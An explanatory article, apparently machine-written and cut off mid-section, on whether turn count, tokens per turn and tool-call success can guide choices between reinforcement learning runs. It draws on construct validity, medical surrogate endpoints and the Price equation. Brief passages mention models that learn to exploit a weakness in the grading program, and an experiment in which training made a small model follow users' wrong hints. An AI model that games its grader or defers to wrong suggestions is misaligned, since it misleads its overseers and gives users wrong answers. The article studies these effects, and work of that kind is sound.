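# Using turn count, tokens per turn and tool-call success to choose between reinforcement learning runs

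## What is trained, what is logged and what has to be chosen

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to teach large language models to use tools such as code interpreters, web search and databases, and to decide what to do next based on the results. Besides the scores, the training software records how many exchanges each attempt took, how much the model wrote in each and, if someone has set up a counter, how often the tools worked. Developers use these extra numbers to check whether training is healthy and what the model has learned, and sometimes to decide which of several trained models to keep.

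### One training step

In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University and two partner institutions trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to solve mathematics problems using a Python interpreter. Each training step draws 32 problems, and the model attempts each one eight times, for a total of 256 attempts. A rollout (also called a "trajectory" or "episode") is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or to the point where a limit cuts it off. The eight rollouts on a problem differ because the model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities it has computed.

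The model starts a rollout with a message containing some reasoning, followed by either a short Python program or a final answer. The program is a tool call, marked so that the surrounding software can recognise it. The software runs the program for up to three seconds and returns the result to the model. A turn is one model message plus the reply from the environment, which is whatever responds to the model, such as an interpreter, a database or a simulated customer. In this experiment, a rollout can last up to six turns of at most 2,048 tokens each.

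*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes the same loop in symbols. At turn $t$ the model has a history $h_t$, which contains the task and everything written or returned so far. It draws an action $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$, where the policy $\pi$ is the model treated as a rule for choosing actions, and the environment returns an observation $o_{t+1}$. After at most $T$ turns, a checker gives the whole rollout $\tau$ a single numerical reward $R(\tau)$. In the mathematics experiment, the reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This reward does not depend on whether the model ran any code or how much it wrote.

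Then the model's weights change. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the rollouts on one problem with each other. In the basic form that Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents, rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct rollouts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. It excludes text returned by the tools because the model did not write it. If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that step.

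The mathematics experiment uses a variant that counts each reward once per turn when it computes the mean and standard deviation. If the two correct rollouts took two turns each and the six wrong ones took six each, the mean would drop from 0.25 to 0.10, and the advantage of a correct rollout would rise to 3. Turn count can therefore affect training even when the reward doesn't depend on it.

A run is one complete execution of this training, with one configuration and one random seed (the number that determines the random draws). The configuration covers the data, the reward, the algorithm and its numerical settings, and the limits on turns and tokens. During a run, the software periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

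The developer's goal, called the target here, is usually something other than a high reward on the training problems, such as a model that solves new problems for real users at an acceptable cost. The target is expensive or impossible to measure directly, so the developer uses proxies, which are measurable quantities that should move with it. Reward is itself a proxy, and often a visible compromise. The introductory example in Thinking Machines' *Your First RL Run*, written for the company's training service Tinker, gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts 0.1 if the answer is badly formatted.

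### What the software records

Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs* lists the files that a Tinker run writes. Each training step adds a line with all the averages to one file, another file stores the configuration, and a third stores the saved checkpoints. The field names below come from that page, the documentation of Hugging Face's TRL library, and WalkingLabs' *Training Metrics Glossary*, which explains the names used in the open-source library verl and similar software.

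| Field | Software | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `env/all/reward/total` | Tinker | mean total reward over the rollouts |
| `ac_tokens_per_turn` | Tinker | mean number of tokens the model generated per turn |
| `entropy` | Tinker, TRL | how spread out the model's token probabilities are |
| `num_turns/min`, `/mean`, `/max` | verl | fewest, average and most turns |
| `response_length/clip_ratio` | verl | share of responses that hit the length limit |
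| `completions/mean_length` | TRL | mean length of the model's output, tool text left out |

Developers may have to count tool calls themselves. ART, a training library, logs reward, errors, losses and costs by default. OpenPipe's *Tracking Metrics* shows how to attach a `tool_calls` count to each rollout, which ART then averages. Logging a success rate takes one more line of the same kind, but the developer has to decide what success means.

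The averages hide a lot of detail, but Tinker also records the length of the input and of the model's output at each turn of every rollout, so a developer can recompute any average in a different way. By default, Tinker saves full transcripts for only four groups of rollouts per step. Anyone who wants to check later whether the tool calls were sensible should raise that setting before the run starts.

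### Three measures and their formulas

A behavioural measure is a number computed from what the model did in its rollouts, separate from the reward. Take $n$ rollouts. Let rollout $i$ have $S_i$ turns and $L_i$ tokens written by the model, and let it make $c_i$ tool calls, of which $w_i$ work. Then

$$\text{mean turns} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i S_i \qquad \text{tokens per turn} = \frac{\sum_i L_i}{\sum_i S_i} \qquad \text{tool-call success} = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

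The last two formulas pool all the rollouts before dividing. One could just as well compute each rollout's ratio and average those, but the answer would differ. Suppose run A has two rollouts of 1,200 tokens each. The first takes 2 turns and makes one tool call, which succeeds. The second takes 6 turns and makes five calls, two of which succeed. Pooling gives 2,400 / 8 = 300 tokens per turn and 3 / 6 = 50% success. Averaging the per-rollout ratios gives (600 + 200) / 2 = 400 tokens per turn and (100% + 40%) / 2 = 70% success.

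Now let run B have two rollouts of four turns each, with 350 tokens in every turn. Run B scores 350 either way. Run A is therefore the terser run if the developer pools and the wordier one if the developer averages by rollout, and a rule such as "keep the terser run" would pick a different winner depending on a line of logging code. The gap follows a simple identity:

$$\frac{\sum_i L_i}{\sum_i S_i} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{L_i}{S_i} = \frac{\text{Cov}(S_i,\, L_i/S_i)}{\text{mean}(S_i)}$$

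It disappears when long and short rollouts have turns of similar size, and grows as their turn sizes diverge. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* derives an identity of the same form to show how weighting by length changes the training signal on tool calls.

The success rate is undefined for rollouts without any tool call, because it is zero divided by zero. In one run of the same experiment, the model nearly stopped using Python. It made 730 calls over 100 training steps, all of them in 27 of the steps, and 580 of the calls executed, a pooled rate of 79.45%. The plotted curve assigns zero to every step without calls, so its average over the 100 steps could not have exceeded 27% even if every call had worked. A reader of the curve would think the tools were broken, when the model had mostly stopped calling them.

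The code of the training libraries contains similar choices. The averaging function in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.experience.metric_utils* divides by the batch size, not by the number of values it receives. If only 64 of 256 rollouts supply a value, the logged mean is a quarter of the mean among those 64. AgentScope's *Monitor Metrics Reference* describes averaging first over repeated attempts at a task and then over tasks, so the dashboard figure can be an average of averages. None of these choices is wrong, but numbers from two runs are comparable only if the same code computed both.

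### What counts as a turn, a token or a success

AWS defines a turn much as above: one action by the agent (the model acting with its tools) and the environment's response. Other sources count differently. Suppose a user asks a question, and the model calls a search tool, reads the result, calls a calculator, reads that result and answers. By the definition used here, that is three turns, the last with no response from the environment. Oumi's analysis software would count six, because its `num_turns` includes every message. In *CM2* (2026), a turn runs from a user's query to the model's final reply and includes the tool calls as steps, so the whole exchange is one turn. *LOGIGEN* (2026) also counts user–agent rounds as turns, and reports the model's messages and its tool calls separately.

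verl's *Agent Loop* stores the model's text and the tools' output in one sequence, with a mask that marks each token 1 if the model generated it and 0 if a tool did. A token count that ignores the mask includes the tool output, so a model that has learned to open large files would appear to be writing more.

"Success" is the least precise of the three terms. A tool call can fail to parse because the model got the format wrong, parse but fail to execute because the program crashes or the service is down, or execute but return a useless result. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment of 1,665 retail tools, some of them deliberately sabotaged. One kind of sabotaged tool returns an explicit error such as "endpoint unavailable". Another returns a plausible-looking record with a senseless value, such as a refund status of "tuna", and a log of executed calls would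 still list that call as a success. Parsing and execution are easy to record automatically, but deciding whether a result is useful usually requires judgement about the task.

### Choosing a run

At the end of a project, a team may have several runs, each with several checkpoints, and must choose one model to keep. The obvious choice is the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out tasks. *PragReST* (2026), a project on implied meaning in language, saves a checkpoint at every update, scores them all with the training reward on one fixed set of new questions, and keeps the best. Using new questions protects against choosing a model that has memorised the training questions, but not against choosing one that has learned to exploit a weakness in the grading program, because the same program scores the checkpoints.

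Noise is a more common problem. *Turbo Harness* (2026) trains a model to edit the software scaffold around a second model that repairs code, and selects checkpoints by pass rate on 99 validation problems. At a pass rate near 50%, the standard error on 99 problems is about five percentage points. In one series, the best checkpoint scored 52.5% and the runner-up considered for selection scored 49.5%, a difference of three problems. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), which trains agents by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, reports that neighbouring checkpoints often differ by less than their confidence intervals, and calls reliable selection on a small budget an open question.

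The highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate the chosen checkpoint's true pass rate. If twenty checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about nine points too high on a test of that size. Checkpoints from one run, scored on the same problems, have correlated errors, so the real figure is smaller. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) recomputed its comparisons under different selection rules and found that picking the best checkpoint, instead of the one at a fixed training budget, added 1.98 points for the baseline methods and 1.71 for its own. Changing the rule also reversed several comparisons with margins of less than a point.

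More evaluation would reduce the noise, but it takes money and compute. *Turbo Harness* caps spending at $3 per problem, so one pass over its 99 validation problems can cost up to $297 for each checkpoint. The mathematics experiment samples 32 answers per question, so its 500-question benchmark alone requires 16,000 rollouts per model. Behavioural measures need almost no extra compute by comparison, because training has already produced the rollouts.

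These metrics can also differ sharply between runs with similar training reward. The run that had nearly stopped calling Python used a tool in 1.49% of its rollouts and reached 49.17% training accuracy over its first 100 steps. A second run, trained with a method designed to keep tool calls from dying out, used a tool in 75.76% of its rollouts and reached 48.09% training accuracy. Despite the slightly lower training accuracy, the second method averaged 33.24% on six test benchmarks, against 28.59% for the first. This is one pair of runs with one training seed, and the two methods differ in more than their tool use, so the comparison doesn't show that runs with more tool calls are generally better.

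How far a developer can trust a behavioural measure depends on how they use it. The least demanding use is fault detection. WalkingLabs says a sudden jump in the maximum number of turns may mean the model is looping, or a tool is failing and the model keeps retrying. For this purpose, the measure only has to change when something breaks, and the developer can identify a false alarm by reading the transcripts for a few minutes.

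Describing a run with these metrics requires accurate counts and a stated definition of each metric. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) reports that its model, after training, completed the same task in half as many turns, with 3.5 times less text and every action correct. These figures describe what changed, whether or not fewer turns would be a good sign in any other run.

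Selection, which means using the measure to decide which runs or checkpoints to keep, requires much more. Across the runs being compared, a better value of the measure has to go with better performance on the target, and the developer has to know beforehand which direction is better. *Turbo Harness* stops short of this by using entropy only as a veto. It rejected its top-scoring checkpoint, at 52.5%, because entropy had collapsed to 0.066, against roughly 0.45 to 0.59 at the earlier checkpoints, and then chose among the rest by pass rate. This meant giving up three points, less than the five-point standard error, to avoid a model whose output had lost most of its variety. Ranking healthy runs by turn count would be riskier. The tool-calling agent that halved its turns had become more efficient. The mathematics model that gave up Python also needed few turns, since a rollout without a tool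 call is normally a single message, but its method did worse on the benchmarks. Whether a low turn count favours a run therefore depends on what makes the measure valid for the task.

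## What would make a behavioural measure valid

Psychologists faced this problem when they used test scores to measure attributes such as intelligence or anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct validity in psychological tests*, called such an attribute a construct and asked what evidence would justify treating a score as a measure of it. They argued that the construct has to belong to a network of stated relationships, some of which an investigator can check. If a test measures proneness to anxiety, people with high scores should sweat more when they hear that they have failed an exam, and patients diagnosed with an anxiety state should score higher than other patients. Each correct prediction gives the interpretation some support, while a failed one means that something is wrong with the test, the theory or the experiment.

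The same reasoning applies to tool-call success in a training log. If it measures skill with tools, a run with a higher rate should also do better with tools that were not in its training, and it should lose more accuracy if the developer takes the tools away. A run could reach 98% by making only trivial calls, and it would probably fail both checks.

Cronbach and Meehl argued that a measure is validated for a particular use: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Evidence that turn count helps detect faults therefore doesn't validate using it to rank healthy runs.

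Cronbach and Meehl's example of coaching is close to what happens in reinforcement learning. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and the pupil also does better at school, the test is a reasonable measure of intellectual functioning. If only the score rises, they conclude that the test has poor validity for that purpose. Training is a very intensive form of coaching, so a measure that tracked skill in the starting model may stop tracking it after a few hundred updates. They also thought that, until the evidence is in, a test should be used only to suggest ideas to confirm by other means, and never as the basis for a final decision, which here would include deleting a run's checkpoints.

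Benchmark designers have recently adopted the same ideas. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks, convergent and discriminant validity. Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should broadly agree with each other (convergent) and correlate less with benchmarks of other abilities (discriminant). A developer could check tool-call success the same way, by having people grade a sample of calls for usefulness. The logged rate should agree more closely with those grades than with, say, the length of the model's messages.

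Published benchmarks often fall well short of this standard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences by 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One of the paper's recommendations is to measure the phenomenon and nothing else. Yet 21.1% of the benchmarks required structured output formats, which can be difficult for a model in their own right, so a low score may reflect trouble with the format. A tool-call success rate that counts parsed calls has the same problem. These benchmarks were at least designed to measure something in particular, whereas turn count is logged mainly because it is easy to count.

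### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

The most developed theory of substitute measures comes from clinical trials, where a proxy is called a surrogate endpoint and the outcome researchers care about is called the true endpoint. Blood pressure, for example, can be a surrogate endpoint for heart disease.

A treatment can improve a surrogate measure and still worsen the outcome that the surrogate is meant to predict. Premature ventricular contractions, a kind of extra heartbeat, are a warning sign of sudden death in people who have had a heart attack. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* recounts that doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, without verified evidence that this prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the practice by randomly assigning each patient either to a drug already shown to suppress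 that patient's extra beats or to a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

Patients with the extra beats were at higher risk, as originally observed. The mistake was to infer that a treatment that reduced the beats would also reduce the risk.

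A formal condition that rules out this inference appeared in the same year as CAST's first results. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, defined a surrogate as a variable for which a test of "no treatment effect" is also a valid test of "no treatment effect" on the true endpoint. Write $S$ for the surrogate, $T$ for the true endpoint and $Z$ for the treatment (the letters have nothing to do with turns here), and $f$ for a probability distribution. The definition is then

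$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T)$$

Checking this directly would take a large number of experiments, so Prentice proposed conditions that are easier to work with. The surrogate has to carry some information about the true endpoint, $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$, and it has to satisfy

$$f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$$

The surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help you predict the outcome. Encainide and flecainide violated this condition because they affected survival in some way that the count of extra heartbeats did not reflect.

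For a developer, the surrogate is a behavioural measure, the true endpoint is the target and the treatment is the configuration. The condition requires that two configurations with the same turn count have the same chance of success. This is hard to meet because a low turn count can result from efficiency or from an abandoned tool, as the earlier runs showed, and a change to the reward or the data can easily change how often each occurs.

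Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, turn count might be a fair guide when runs differ only in learning rate, but useless when they have different tools or turn limits. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often any surrogate would meet his condition.

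These limits also apply to unfavourable results. CAST enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended its result to patients with quite different heart conditions. Similarly, a developer who finds that turn count is misleading for web search has not shown that it is misleading for code repair.

### Patients and trials, rollouts and runs

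Prentice's condition is also hard to test, because failing to find a leftover treatment effect doesn't prove that there is none. Freedman and colleagues (1992) proposed instead estimating the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) applied this method to two large trials in ovarian cancer and got an estimate of 134%, although a true proportion can't exceed 100%.

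They proposed to measure two associations separately. For patient $j$ in trial $i$, with $Z_{ij}$ equal to 1 for the new treatment and 0 for the old one, they write

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij} \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the effect of the treatment on the surrogate in trial $i$, and $\beta_i$ is its effect on the true endpoint. The $\varepsilon$ terms are what remains of each patient's result after removing the effects of trial and treatment. In simplified form, the two associations are

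$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \text{corr}(\varepsilon_S, \varepsilon_T)^2 \qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = \text{corr}(\alpha, \beta)^2$$

A surrogate endpoint can be correlated with the true endpoint across patients or across trials. The correlation across patients is high if patients who do unusually well on the surrogate also do unusually well on the true endpoint. The correlation across trials is high if trials in which the treatment moved the surrogate a lot also showed a large effect on the true endpoint. Only the correlation across trials lets anyone predict a new treatment's effect on the true endpoint from its effect on the surrogate, and estimating it takes more than one trial because each trial gives only one pair of effects.

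In the ovarian cancer data, time until the disease progressed was a good surrogate for survival, with values of 0.89 across patients and 0.94 across trials. In a trial on age-related vision loss, Buyse and colleagues tested visual acuity at six months as a surrogate for visual acuity at twelve. The corresponding values were only 0.48 and 0.69, and they judged the surrogate unreliable, even though it was the same measurement on the same people. Developers who stop weak-looking runs early similarly assume that early results predict later ones.

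In reinforcement learning, a rollout corresponds to a patient. A trial corresponds to a comparison between a run and a baseline run that started from the same model and attempted the same tasks, because a trial includes both treated and untreated patients, while a run has only one configuration. If all the runs share one baseline, the developer can simply correlate run averages, because subtracting the baseline would shift them all equally and leave the correlation unchanged. If the runs started from different models or used different tasks, the developer should correlate each run's difference from its own baseline.

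The rollout-level correlation is between a measure and success across single rollouts. The run-level correlation is between a measure's average in a run and that run's performance on the target, across runs. The two are easy to confuse, but choosing a run requires the run-level correlation.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Three runs attempt the same tasks, all equally hard. Within each run, ten extra turns on a task raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points.

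| Run (invented) | Mean turns | Success rate | Success rate of its 30-turn rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60% | 65% |
| B | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 40 | 40% | 35% |

Within each run, rollouts with more turns succeed more often. Across the three runs, however, the correlation between turns and success is exactly −1, and success is 10 points lower for every ten extra turns. Both patterns can hold because run A's model might go straight to the relevant file while run C's model wanders, yet both do better when they take a few more turns to check their work. A developer who concluded from the rollouts within each run that longer is better, and so kept run C, would end up with a model 20 points worse than run A's.

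The last column shows that Prentice's condition fails. Among rollouts of exactly 30 turns, the success rate is 65%, 50% or 35% depending on the run, so turn count does not account for all of the configuration's effect on success.

Pooling the rollouts of all three runs would not help, because the sign of the pooled correlation depends on how much turn counts vary within a run. If the standard deviation within a run is below about 11.5 turns, the difference between runs dominates and the correlation is negative; above that, it is positive.

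Most published evidence about turns and success compares individual rollouts. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), for example, sorts one model's rollouts on four research benchmarks by the number of tool calls. Accuracy was generally higher with fewer calls and averaged 17.5% in rollouts with more than 40, though the few rollouts with no calls also did worse, at 66.7% against 81.3%. Harder tasks take more searching, which could explain most of this pattern. The rollouts also all come from one model, so they don't show whether a run that averages fewer calls is the better one to keep.

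### What a proper test would need

A validation study for run selection has to treat the run as its unit, so it needs many runs. If the observed correlation between a measure and the target is 0.6, the usual 95% confidence interval with ten runs is about −0.05 to 0.89, which includes zero. With thirty runs, it narrows to about 0.31 to 0.79. A million rollouts from the same ten runs would make each run's average more precise, but the correlation would still be estimated from only ten data points.

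The runs also have to differ enough from each other. Buyse and colleagues simulated trials of ten patients each and counted how often the software could fit their full model. When the trials differed little, it fitted the model in 98% of attempts with fifty trials and 44% with ten. When the trials differed more, it fitted the model in 82% of attempts with ten. A comparison of thirty runs that differ only in their random seed would mostly measure noise. A useful set would vary the settings that the developer expects to choose between, with a few seeds for each.

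Four ovarian cancer trials were too few for this analysis, so Buyse and colleagues split the two large ones by treatment centre, which gave them 50 units. A developer with a handful of runs would not get comparable units by counting every checkpoint separately. Successive checkpoints are more like repeated visits by one patient than new centres, because they share a configuration, a seed and most of their training.

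The target needs a source other than the training reward. Otherwise, any behaviour that correlates with fooling the grader will look like a good sign. The problem is worse if the reward already contains the measure, for example through a penalty on turns, because part of the correlation then exists by construction. Held-out tasks with a different grader, or human judgement of a sample, would avoid this. Computing the measure and the target from separate rollouts is also better. If both come from the same small batch, chance variation affects them together, and some of the rollout-level correlation appears in the run-level correlation.

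The measurement conditions have to stay the same across runs. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that scores on tool-calling tests can change substantially with the random seed, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and how the software assembles a multi-turn conversation. If these vary between runs, they can create a correlation or hide a real one.

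Even a strong correlation across many runs does not show why it holds. A high learning rate might make rollouts longer and separately make the model worse. Turn count would then be a useful warning until someone changed a setting that affects only length. This matters much more if future runs will come from a different mix of configurations, so the third requirement is an intervention that changes the measure and as little else as possible. One candidate is to let a finished model send several tool calls in one message, which lowers the turn count for the same work. If success stays the same, the turn count itself was not affecting it.

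Changing the turn limit is a less clean intervention. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) did this with an agent that navigates code repositories and found that a higher limit generally improved performance before and after reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that cutting the agent off early hurts performance. It is little help in choosing between runs, because run A in the invented example would also gain from extra turns and is still the run with the fewest turns.

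Finally, someone has to choose the rule before seeing the results and then test it on new runs. With three measures, two directions and several ways of averaging, some combination will fit almost any set of ten runs.

A limited search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no study that correlates behavioural measures with outcomes across many runs. The available comparisons involve two or three runs each, including the two OpenThoughts-Agent runs that learned opposite behaviour on the same pipeline. In *CARE-PO* (2026), a project on making tool use more efficient, a 27-billion-parameter model trained with a competing method, OTC-PO, stopped making tool calls, and its training success rate also fell. Training with the project's own method settled at about three calls per rollout, with no decline in success. This comparison suggests that continued tool use is a good sign, but the two runs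 used different training methods, which may have affected tool calls and success separately.

*PRIOR* (2026) comes closest to a run-level test, and its results point the other way. It applied the same reinforcement learning recipe to three versions of a model, which had first learned by imitation from examples with few, a moderate number or many tool calls. All three finished with about the same training accuracy and similar final accuracy with tools available, but their tool use differed sharply. The version that started from examples with the fewest calls ended up using a tool in about 75% of its rollouts, while starting from more calls did not reliably make tool use last. Three runs are too few to show that tool use and accuracy are unrelated, but these runs differed far more in tool use than in training accuracy, as did the two mathematics runs described earlier.

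*PRIOR* then tested the finished models with their tools switched off. The version trained on the fewest calls did about as well without tools as with them, and the other two did better without them. A developer looking only at accuracy would have seen three models that scored the same, and one counting calls would not have known that tools were making the answers worse in two of the runs.

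## Why behaviour changes when only the reward is trained

The reward in the mathematics experiment depended only on the final answer, yet the model in one run almost stopped using Python. This can happen because an update makes whole rollouts more or less probable, including their length, number of turns and tool calls as well as their answers. If successful attempts at a task tend to be longer than failed ones, the model will tend to write more, whether or not the extra length contributed to the success.

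In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares the foxes to what it calls trait hitchhiking, in which training makes a behaviour more or less common although the reward does not explicitly target it. The paper describes trait hitchhiking with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to track how gene frequencies change under natural selection.

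### The Price equation for one update

Let $x$ be a task and $a$ a rollout on it. Before update $t$, the pair has probability $\Pr_t(x,a)$, which is the chance of drawing the task times the chance of the rollout. A trait score $s(x,a)$ is any number computed from the pair, such as its number of turns. The average level of the trait is

$$T_t = \sum_{x,a} \Pr\nolimits_t(x,a)\, s(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_t[s]$$

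The update changes the probabilities. Write the change as a ratio, $\omega_t(x,a) = \Pr_{t+1}(x,a) / \Pr_t(x,a)$, so that $\omega = 1.2$ means the rollout has become 20% more probable. The new probabilities have to sum to 1, so the average of $\omega$ under the old ones is also 1. The new trait level is $\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s]$, and the change is therefore

$$\Delta T_t = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s] - \mathbb{E}_t[s] = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s] - \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t]\,\mathbb{E}_t[s] = \text{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s)$$

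The average level of a trait rises by exactly its covariance with the change in probability. If the score of a given rollout can itself change, by $\Delta s_t$, a second term appears:

$$\Delta T_t = \underbrace{\text{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s_t)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t\, \Delta s_t]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

This is an identity. It holds for any training algorithm, provided the update doesn't produce rollouts that previously had a probability of exactly zero.

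The transmission term is zero for anything a program counts in a fixed transcript, such as turns, because the count is the same whichever checkpoint produced the transcript. The term matters if the developer uses a second language model to judge whether tool calls were useful and replaces that judge partway through the run, because the same transcript can then get a different score. Pooled tokens per turn and pooled tool-call success are each a ratio of two averages, so the equation applies to the numerator and the denominator separately.

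When the model uses tools, the rollout includes the environment's replies. Their probabilities cancel in $\omega$ as long as the tools behave the same way before and after the update. If a search service starts failing mid-run, tool-call success will drop even if the model hasn't changed.

The equation also implies that the correlation to check in the logs is the one between turns and success within each task. The model's probabilities sum to 1 on each task separately, so $\omega$ also averages 1 on each task, and the selection term is an average of covariances within tasks. Suppose hard tasks take ten turns and usually fail, while easy ones take two and usually succeed. Turns and success will have a strong negative correlation in the pooled logs, but this difference between tasks adds nothing to the selection term. Turn count falls only if, among attempts at the same task, the shorter ones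 gain probability.

### A worked example

Take a task on which 40% of the model's rollouts are long and 60% are short. Long rollouts succeed 60% of the time and short ones 40%, so the overall success rate is $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$. Score a long rollout 1 and a short one 0. The crudest possible update reweights rollouts by their reward: it multiplies the probability of each successful one by $1/0.48$, about 2.08, and that of each failed one by zero. Long rollouts made up 0.24 of the 0.48 that succeeded, so their share rises from 40% to 50%. The covariance gives the same answer:

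$$\text{Cov}(\omega, s) = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = 0.50 - 1 \times 0.40 = 0.10$$

A real update is much smaller. In an idealised small GRPO step, $\omega \approx 1 + \epsilon A$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is a small number that depends mainly on the learning rate. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the long share would rise from 40% to about 41%.

The calculation did not take into account why long rollouts succeed more often. Length itself may help, in which case the success rates stay at 60% for long rollouts and 40% for short ones. Or length may have no effect, and rollouts in which the model checks its work may succeed 80% of the time and the others 20%, whatever their length. If two thirds of the long rollouts and one third of the short ones contain a check, the success rates still start at 60% and 40%. Suppose each update multiplies the share of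 every kind of rollout by its success rate, then rescales the shares to sum to 100%.

| Updates (invented example) | Length helps: long share | Length helps: success rate | Only checking helps: long share | Only checking helps: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 48% | 40% | 48% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 60% | 52% | 55% | 76% |
| 3 | 69% | 54% | 57% | 79% |
| many | 100% | 60% | 57% | 80% |

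The first update raises the share of long rollouts by the same amount in both cases. In the case where only checking helps, that share then stops rising at 57%, because almost every rollout now contains a check and long rollouts no longer succeed more often than short ones. Across the updates, however, the correlation between the share of long rollouts and the success rate is exactly 1 in both cases. A developer who sees the two curves rise together therefore learns almost nothing about whether longer rollouts are better.

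Redwood Research's behavioral selection model is a qualitative, causal account of how training shapes an AI system. In this model, training selects a cognitive pattern to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected, though implicit priors also affect which patterns end up likely. Checking fits this description directly. In the second case, length doesn't cause its own selection, but its average still rises, and the Price equation includes that rise too.

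### Traits that had no place in the reward

Soubki and colleagues began with a version of the checking example that they could compute exactly. Their policy was a table, not a neural network, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, all equally likely at the start. Each of the 8,192 prompt-action pairs had a hidden quality, which determined its chance of earning a reward, and a fixed yes-or-no trait. They could make the trait correlate with high or low quality, but the reward never depended on the trait itself.

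Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. The expected reward followed the same path in every setting, so nobody could have told from the reward curve whether the trait was becoming more or less common. The summed covariances necessarily matched the trait curve, because the equation is an identity and every term was computed from the whole table. Estimating the covariance from 64 or more samples per update kept the final error to about half a percentage point, while smaller samples gave errors of up to 2.4 points.

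They then trained a real but very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise. In five conditions, each prompt included a hint from a user, such as "My guess is B," which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. A control condition had no hints. Each condition was run with three seeds, making 18 runs. Each run had 100 updates, and each update used 16 questions with eight answers per question.

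Soubki and colleagues measured how much the model deferred to the user by showing it 512 fixed questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score is how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the prompt suggested it than when the prompt suggested the other wrong option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1. By the end of training, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The score stayed near 0 for models whose hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time and for those trained without hints. The summed Price estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

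We would expect this pattern if the model was mostly guessing. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time. Copying a hint that is right 25% of the time earns the same reward as guessing, but copying one that is right half the time earns twice as much. Hint-following therefore differs from the trait in the table, because it did produce reward during training. A developer still would not want it, since the model would give a wrong answer whenever the user suggested one.

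The same thing could happen to turn count. If the search tool in training nearly always returns the right page first, a model may learn to stop at the first result. Its turn count would fall while its reward rose, but it would do badly with a worse search engine.

### When the score of a rollout can change

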